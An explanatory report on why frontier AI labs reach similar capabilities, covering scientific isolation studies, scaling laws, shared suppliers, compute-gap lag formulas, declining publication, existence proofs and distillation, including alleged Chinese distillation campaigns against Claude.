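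The First World War sharply reduced contact between Allied and German scientists. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists kept scientists from Germany and its former allies out of most international meetings, and the boycott didn't formally end until 1926.

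Citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to domestic research. Citations to the other camp's prewar work did not fall in the same way, so it is more likely that scientists hadn't seen the new research than that they had read it and refused to cite an enemy. A refusal should have reduced citations to the older papers too.

The two camps also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a statistical method that recognises related words. The similarity of titles to those from the other camp fell by half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to titles from their own country. Their similarity to titles from foreign countries on the same side did not fall significantly.

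Governments on each side gave scientists military problems to solve during the war, which could explain some of the gap. But that work largely ended in 1918, and the camps did not fully converge afterwards. Clancy reports that the gap widened through the war and stopped growing once journals were circulating again. This fits the idea that the scientists' work diverged because they were missing each other's news, and that the boycott kept them from fully catching up.

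Losing access to the other camp's research also slowed scientists down. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from that camp, while American biologists relied more on domestic work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'.

During the Cold War, which lasted much longer, Soviet and American mathematics developed separately, according to a study by Borjas and Doran that Clancy describes. Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold started the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than their numbers would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done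 a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply.

These examples show that a result could be within reach for decades without the other side finding it, but not that this was typical of major results. The arrival of Soviet mathematics had little effect on the total number of American papers or the citations they received. The most important ideas may have crossed the border earlier, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that stayed inside the country had an American counterpart. This would help to distinguish results that both sides found because the ideas were ripe from results that spread through communication.

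The divergence under isolation is still good evidence that communication keeps researchers working on similar topics. In 1914 both sides had the same published knowledge and many capable scientists, yet their topics diverged within a few years. Papers and meetings seem to influence which of the many possible next steps researchers take.

Communication can also prevent duplicates, as Ogburn and Merton argued. Lück and colleagues studied what happened when the American patent system began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. The change reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15%, according to Clancy, so most of the duplication continued.

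### From scientists to AI labs

AI labs match one another much sooner than the rates for ordinary science would suggest. Several labs now match the frontier about four to six months after another lab reaches it. If a rival that is still behind has a 50% chance of catching up in each six-month period, it has a 75% chance of doing so within a year. That is far above the 2 to 3% in Clancy's calculation and even the 10% he supposes for important ideas. But the AI figure also reflects what the rival learned from the leader, so it doesn't measure the rate of independent discovery.

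Duplication is likely to be more common among AI labs, even without copying. The labs all publicly pursue more capable general models and test them on many of the same benchmarks, so they meet Hill and Stein's condition that people agree on what matters. Each can also fund years of work on a problem. And many different systems can have the same capability, whereas a protein has essentially one shape to find.

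AI labs also have less reason than scientists to stop when a rival makes a discovery first. A scientist whose rival publishes first usually gets less credit and may drop the project, while an AI company can still sell a model that matches the leader's. News of a rival's success therefore prevents less duplication in AI than in science, and may encourage it.

The low rates may still apply to particular techniques. Clancy thinks science has many backups for its broad direction but few for the details. Similarly, several labs might be close to a general ability they are all seeking, while only one is likely to find an odd training method nobody else thinks is worth trying. How long that lab's lead lasts would depend on whether the others need the same method or can get the same result another way.

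The isolation studies are even harder to apply, because no frontier lab has been cut off from its rivals as Soviet mathematicians were. Labs that keep their methods secret still see each other's products every few months. In the First World War, the two camps' research diverged only gradually, even though a German journal took more than a year to reach Harvard.

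## Shared evidence about what to build next

Since 2020, scaling laws have been the most important evidence that labs share about what to build next. They let a lab estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, or word fragment, in a text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so a lower loss is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that predicts the loss, *L*, from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on:

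*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *N* is the number of parameters, the learned numbers inside the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens of training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

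Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from the results of smaller training runs. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute, *C*, has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, both extra terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the formula becomes

*L* = *E* + *K*/*C*^γ

where *K* is another constant and γ = *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving the avoidable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, takes about 90 times as much compute. That makes γ about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

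A lab can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss for a run a hundred times larger. Loss is related to what a model can do, which is what customers care about. If a question takes *T* tokens to answer and each token has an avoidable loss of ℓ, the chance of getting every token right is roughly *e*^(−*T*ℓ). With 100 tokens, cutting the avoidable loss from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the success rate from 14% to 37%, and cutting it to 0.005 raises the rate to 61%. This estimate assumes the tokens are independent, which they aren't, but it helps explain how a slow, steady fall in loss can produce a rapid rise in benchmark scores.

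Outsiders can make such forecasts too. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used them to fit a curve relating benchmark scores to the compute used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Any rival could have fitted the same curve before OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out. The curve predicted how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction.

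### Common suppliers and targets

Labs also buy many of the same inputs, often at the same time. Most train on Nvidia chips, although Google relies mainly on its own. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computing power per dollar of chip spending barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new purchases. A new generation of chips can therefore give several labs more computing power for the same money within the same few months. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so much of the hardware behind a model released in 2026 was planned well before anyone could see what rivals would release that year.

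Training text overlaps as well, because the labs all draw on the public web. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), a study of how similar different models are internally, acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable for models of this size, so it counts models as independently trained even if they share some data.

Reasoning models also need training environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks and an automatic grader. One example is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for an article published in January 2026, and several of them put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing sell environments. Exclusive use costs about four to five times as much, which gives labs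 a strong reason to accept the same material as their competitors. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says it works with all the frontier labs.

Benchmarks influence what the vendors build. Some coding environments closely resemble SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix bugs in real software. A popular benchmark can thus give every lab the same goal and give vendors a template for practice material.

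A shared vendor can also reveal one customer's plans to another. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that labs cut back their work with the data company Scale AI so that Meta, which had bought a large stake in it, couldn't see which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain also found that some labs build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even when no such information passes between them, labs that buy the same environments may end up with similar models.

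### From a compute gap to a lag

If labs follow the same curve, the lag between them depends on how much compute each has. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much compute as a follower, and both multiply their compute by *g* every year. The follower will have the leader's present compute after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = *r*. Solving for *t* gives

lag = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

If *g* is 4, a twofold gap in compute gives a lag of six months, and a tenfold gap gives a lag of about 20 months. So a lab with half its rival's compute can still release a comparable model within a year.

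Algorithmic progress shortens the lag if everyone benefits from it. As Epoch AI points out, a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap at tenfold. But it makes effective compute grow faster, so the follower needs less time to reach the leader's earlier level. If shared progress multiplies efficiency by *s* each year,

lag = ln(*r*) / ln(*g* × *s*)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so *g* is about 5. Estimates of *s* vary much more:

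- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at 1.6 for models of fixed size trained on fixed data.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) arrives at 2.1 by testing individual innovations.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6 from a combination of many benchmarks.
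- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, including later stages of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

| Shared algorithmic progress per year (*s*) | Lag from a twofold gap | Lag from a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 17 months |
| 1.6× | 4 months | 13 months |
| 2.1× | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| 3.5× | 3 months | 10 months |
| 6× | 2.5 months | 8 months |
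| 10× | 2 months | 7 months |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a conservative tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which gives lags of about four months and a year.

The table may make followers look too quick, because some innovations save more compute in larger runs. The transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations of this type. A follower doesn't get their full benefit until its own runs are as large as the leader's were, so these gains don't shorten the lag. Counting only the other 12% reduces *s* from 2.1 to about 1.1 and raises the lag that results from a tenfold gap to 16 months. But the experiments behind this estimate used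 at most 10¹⁸ operations, far fewer than a frontier run, and left out most improvements in data.

The formula also assumes that both labs get each new method at the same time. If the follower gets them *d* years late, the lag becomes

lag = (ln(*r*) + *d* × ln(*s*)) / ln(*g* × *s*)

Suppose two labs have equal compute, but one learns every new method six months after the other. With *g* at 5 and *s* at 3.5, its models will lag by about two and a half months, because its growing compute partly makes up for the methods it hasn't learned yet. Secrecy therefore delays a well-funded rival by less time than the methods stay secret.

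A follower whose spending stops growing is in a worse position. If chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year (Epoch AI's figure) and *s* is 3.5, the follower's effective compute grows about 5-fold a year while the leader's grows 17.5-fold. If they start with equal compute, the follower reaches the leader's one-year level nine months late and the leader's three-year level more than two years late. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap on a test with a maximum score will still close eventually, since both models approach the maximum. The labs can therefore look closer on benchmarks even as the lag in months grows.

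### How well the formula fits

The formula predicts a steady lag if the compute gap and growth rates stay the same, which roughly fits China and the United States. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries hasn't changed much, and thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

The size of the lag is harder to explain. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. A tenfold gap would produce the average Chinese lag of seven months only if effective compute grew about 52-fold a year. That would require algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and none of that progress could depend on scale. The gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in total spending, or the followers may have help that the leader didn't.

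Some evidence for such help comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It estimates that the compute needed to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimate measures how little compute anyone has needed to match an earlier model, so it can include gains from copying and distillation as well as from methods that every lab worked out.

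The formula is less accurate for the richest labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic's best model scored about the same as OpenAI's, while Google DeepMind was around five months behind. The estimates include compute used to serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to how much goes into training runs. But a twofold gap in compute amounts to only a few months, and a lab can cancel it by becoming twice as efficient.

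### Whether frontier labs have a secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's own methods. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. The main outcome was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They fitted this equation:

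ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*C*) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is its training compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures improvements common to all developers. The term ν is a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each developer, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The term ε is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

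A tenfold increase in compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Any other effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Better data may explain part of Microsoft's figure, because its Phi models are a well-known example of using synthetic data (text written by other models) to reduce the compute needed. The frontier labs were much closer to each other, at about 6 times for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI when their estimates are converted in the same way. The last three estimates are very uncertain, but they give little sign that one frontier lab had a lasting secret that the others lacked.

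Models from the same developer differed in efficiency even more than these four labs did. After accounting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, and some probably comes from experiments that worked better than others. A company that can't reliably repeat its own best result will find it hard to stay ahead through technique alone.

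Compute mattered most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which is the basis for their headline figure of 80 to 90%. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers' methods added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

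Technique mattered more for small models. The compute major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the drop. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a test of difficult mathematics, compute explained 75% of the best model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. The difference in efficiency between models from the same developer rose to as much as 186-fold.

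These findings support the idea that frontier labs stay close because similar spending gives them similar capabilities. But the 7.5-fold shared progress doesn't show that information spread between labs. The equation treats any improvement as shared if developers made it in the same period, whether they read about it, copied it or found it separately.

### How robust the result is

The share that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute depends heavily on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used the same amount as Grok 4, and the rest of the equation is unchanged, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still 87% of the improvement.

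Compute also seems to have a weaker effect in large models. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately on the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, compute explains about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, or about half if GPT-4.5 was also no larger than Grok 4. Shared progress in this group was worth a factor of about 51 instead of 7.5. Compute was therefore a major cause of progress at the frontier, but a share of 80 to 90% is near the top of the plausible range.

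Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from outside estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model in the last period. They report that compute still dominated, but its exact share is unclear. The contributions they list for that comparison add up to 1.2, but they give a total of 2.5, and the scores imply 1.8.

The analysis also has the weakness of treating each developer's advantage as fixed throughout the data. If one lab found a secret in 2024 and its rivals learned it in 2025, part of its effect would be counted in the leftover term. Labs can change quickly. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,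 and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

### New methods

The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because their use of compute while answering would distort the comparison. Adding the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues excluded made progress at the frontier look less dependent on compute. The exclusion matters because reinforcement learning for reasoning changed how performance scales with compute.

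OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have predicted from a curve fitted to earlier models that more pre-training would help, but not that reasoning techniques existed or how well they would work.

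According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The fivefold yearly growth describes the largest training runs, which didn't always produce the best models. If the best models' compute grew only threefold in that time, a lab with half the leader's compute would have needed at least 19 months to catch up through compute alone. Rivals caught up sooner, so they must also have improved their methods.

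Once a new method works, it can produce a new scaling curve that all the labs can follow. Epoch AI found that tripling the compute spent on reasoning training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that labs could increase reasoning compute about tenfold every four months while it was still a small part of the total. Since reasoning models appeared, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Shared evidence can explain why the labs all improved quickly once they had the method, but not how they all found it within a few months.

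### Why models look alike inside

Models from different developers can also resemble each other internally. A model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar things similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are converging on the same representation of the world as they improve.

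Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. The more powerful the models were, the more closely their representations matched. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that this is stronger evidence of convergence than a match between two language models, which might both have learned the quirks of the same text. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most images contain much that words can't capture.

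Chance can also inflate these measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. If each representation has *d* numbers and researchers test *n* items, the score for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

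Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items in one model, so that the representation of a dog might be paired with that of a teapot. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still showed similarity in which items were closest to each other, but not in how far apart those items were.

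Shared design might explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 after training, and attributes much of the similarity to the transformer design. The 0.864 is weak evidence for the effect of design, because it comes from a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. *Displacement Geometry*, using a different measure, found almost no similarity between untrained models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that the type of design predicted similarity better than the developer or the data source did. Three of the four grouped related words together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms, which suggests that the models had mainly learned which words appear together in text.

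Similar representations are therefore poor evidence that one lab copied another, since a common design, overlapping training text or the structure of the world could produce them without any contact between the labs. They are also weak evidence about timing, because if good models tend to become alike, a lab that reached today's frontier five years late would probably have much the same representations.

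## What rivals learn from papers, announcements and released models

A lab can learn a lot about a rival's work without hiring its staff, by reading its papers, hearing that a project succeeded, or using the finished model and training on its answers. Frontier labs now publish much less about their best models than they did in 2020, but those models have remained similar in capability.

### What a paper lets a reader rebuild

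To repeat a training run, a reader needs the model's design and size, the training data, the amount of compute and a long list of settings. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, the mix of training text and the total compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety.

Papers that look complete can still be hard to use. In July 2026 SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an attempt to reproduce the 168 papers picked for oral sessions at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. Thirty-four papers had more than 40% of their claims confirmed, and only eight had more than 80% confirmed. Some files were missing, some code wouldn't run, and some instructions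 were incomplete. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce.

A frontier lab could probably get more out of these papers than SAI did, because its engineers can fill in missing steps and it only needs the main idea to work. But it may not read them. In the same article, an OpenAI researcher complained of exaggeration and fraud at the top conferences and said that people at frontier labs hardly read papers any more. Epoch AI, however, believes that big labs still follow the academic literature. One researcher's complaint is weak evidence, though labs would rely less on papers once their own unpublished work was more advanced.

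When a lab releases a model's weights, rivals can read the model's design from the files, but the files don't include the training data or the code that produced the weights. Rivals can therefore copy the finished model for free and still not know how to make the next one. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" even though all three have released major open-weight models. Of the 13 companies it scored, only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data.

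### How much less the labs publish

The clearest decline is in what companies disclose about particular models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, more than 90% of them from industry. Developers kept the training code for 80 of them private and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had private code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

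The average score on Stanford HAI's transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from new scoring criteria and from four companies that joined the index in 2025, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some information was lost. Meta, for example, published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

The number of papers has fallen less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the percentage of AI papers with industry funding had declined by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped. It also found that the papers companies still published were better documented than academic ones. One explanation it offers is that the remaining industry papers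 are essentially academic research. If so, the work that companies still explain carefully is mostly work that rivals would gain little from copying.

We can't learn much about 2025 and 2026 from either study of papers, and the labs seem to have become more secretive in those years. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). A current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, according to the passage reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google published the transformer in 2017, and nearly every rival's language models depend on it.

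By mid-2026, secrecy at AI labs had become a common complaint among researchers. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) describes a San Francisco meeting where Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warned that control of AI was moving "behind closed doors." Secrecy also affects outside testing. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

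Leads between the labs have become shorter since 2023 even though the labs have published less, and Stanford HAI's AI Index calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another." This suggests that papers weren't what kept the labs level, though they may still have helped, since other channels may have grown as publishing declined. A six-month embargo on a paper would also put a rival with equal compute only about two and a half months behind.

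### The news that something works

News that something can be done, known as an existence proof, can change a rival's plans even if it contains no technical information.

Suppose a project costs 10 and pays 50 if it succeeds. A lab that gives it a 10% chance of success expects to get back 5, so the project isn't worth starting. The project breaks even at a 20% chance, and at 80% the lab expects to get back 40, a profit of 30. If a rival's announcement raises the lab's estimate from 10% to 80%, the lab should start at once, even though it knows nothing more about the method.

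The 10% is the chance that the thing can be done with present tools, multiplied by the chance that this lab could do it if so. A lab might put the first at 12.5% and the second at 80%, which gives 0.125 × 0.8 = 10%. The announcement settles only whether it can be done. A weaker lab with a 15% chance of succeeding, even knowing that it's possible, would expect to get back 7.5 and should still stay out. Announcements therefore mainly change what labs work on when they already have the skill and hardware to follow up.

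Coming second usually reduces the payoff. But if a project costs 10, has an 80% chance of success and would pay 50 to the lab that gets there first, a second lab breaks even with a payoff of 12.5. The payoff can therefore fall by up to three-quarters before the project loses money on average. A lab that can still sell a matching model will often lose less than that.

Even a small hint about the method can matter as much as the news itself. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, each costs 10 to try, and a lab learns that exactly one of them works. On average, it would need 5.5 attempts to find the right one, which would cost 55, more than the 50 it would earn. If the announcement also rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two attempts and the cost to 20. Companies give hints like this whenever they describe a new model as the result of, say, reinforcement learning. Rivals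 can also find hints in the products themselves. Epoch AI, for example, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the full-sized versions.

Rivals learn most from a success when they didn't expect the method to work. If a scaling curve already gives a lab good reason to build a larger model, it learns little from a rival's success with one. OpenAI's o1 was a better candidate for proof that a method could work, because no earlier scaling curve had suggested that reasoning training would.

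When one AI lab quickly follows another, it can be hard to tell whether the first lab's announcement helped, because the second lab may have been nearly finished when it heard the news. The four-minute mile, a popular comparison, is ambiguous in the same way. Roger Bannister ran the first one in May 1954, and the Australian John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had already run about 4:02 several times, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway.

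### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

A better-documented case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, which won the field's main contest by a wide margin in late 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their paper on their own program, RoseTTAFold, came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full account of AlphaFold 2.

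Until then the academics knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2. It started from the sequences of related proteins and produced a structure in a single trained system. It used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and one part was built so that rotating a protein would rotate the answer in the same way. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the quantities that training optimised or the other training techniques.

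RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, but thinks AlphaFold 2 was probably the more efficient design overall.

The team had the outline as well as the news, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that something is possible. The team was also unusually well prepared, since it came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on the problem for more than two decades and had come second in the same contest. Nobody knows what it would have built in those months without DeepMind's result, but its fast progress after so many years without reaching that level suggests that the news and the outline made a real difference. The missing details mattered too, since the academics still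 fell about ten points short.

### How distillation works

Rivals can learn from a released model that a capability is possible, and they can also distil the model, which means training their own model on its answers. The released model is called the teacher, and the rival's model the student.

In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *w* a probability of *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces

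−Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. An outsider using a closed model usually sees only the text. Training then reduces −ln *q*(*w*) for the one token that the teacher actually wrote. This gives the student less information. If the teacher is split 60 to 40 between two words, the full probabilities reveal that in a single example, while an outsider would need many samples to estimate it. People now use the word distillation for both methods, although Epoch AI points out that the looser use is inaccurate.

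A lab that distils from text writes many prompts in the areas it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It removes bad answers, for example by checking calculations or running code, and trains the student on the rest. The most valuable answers show the working as well as the result, because the student can learn the steps. A lab can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts or write new tasks for reinforcement learning.

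DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model R1 show how much ability one model can pass to another this way. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for AIME, an American school mathematics competition; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
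|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model was much smaller than its teacher.

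The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest student scored only about 9 points above that, compared with more than 46 for R1. Reporting only the MATH result would make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

Distillation itself took little data or compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. By the usual 6*ND* rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model of that size. The distillation run added roughly 0.02% to the student's training compute. A follower still has to build or borrow a good base model, but it can skip much of the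 work of finding out how to make that model reason.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

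The alleged campaigns ranged from over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange and a lower count of 10 million exchanges. Even at $40 per million tokens, the output price of Anthropic's top model in November 2026, that would cost only $4 million. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

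On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into its own small models, so text from Claude alone probably can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. But Anthropic could only count the traffic it detected, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models too. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers in some of its requests, and such grades can be useful even in small amounts.

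A follower can also switch quickly to learning from a newer model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The American government made a broader accusation in September, when *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspected distillation, to alter their models' answers subtly so that the answers would be less useful as training data.

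Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions. Some came out after mid-2025. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

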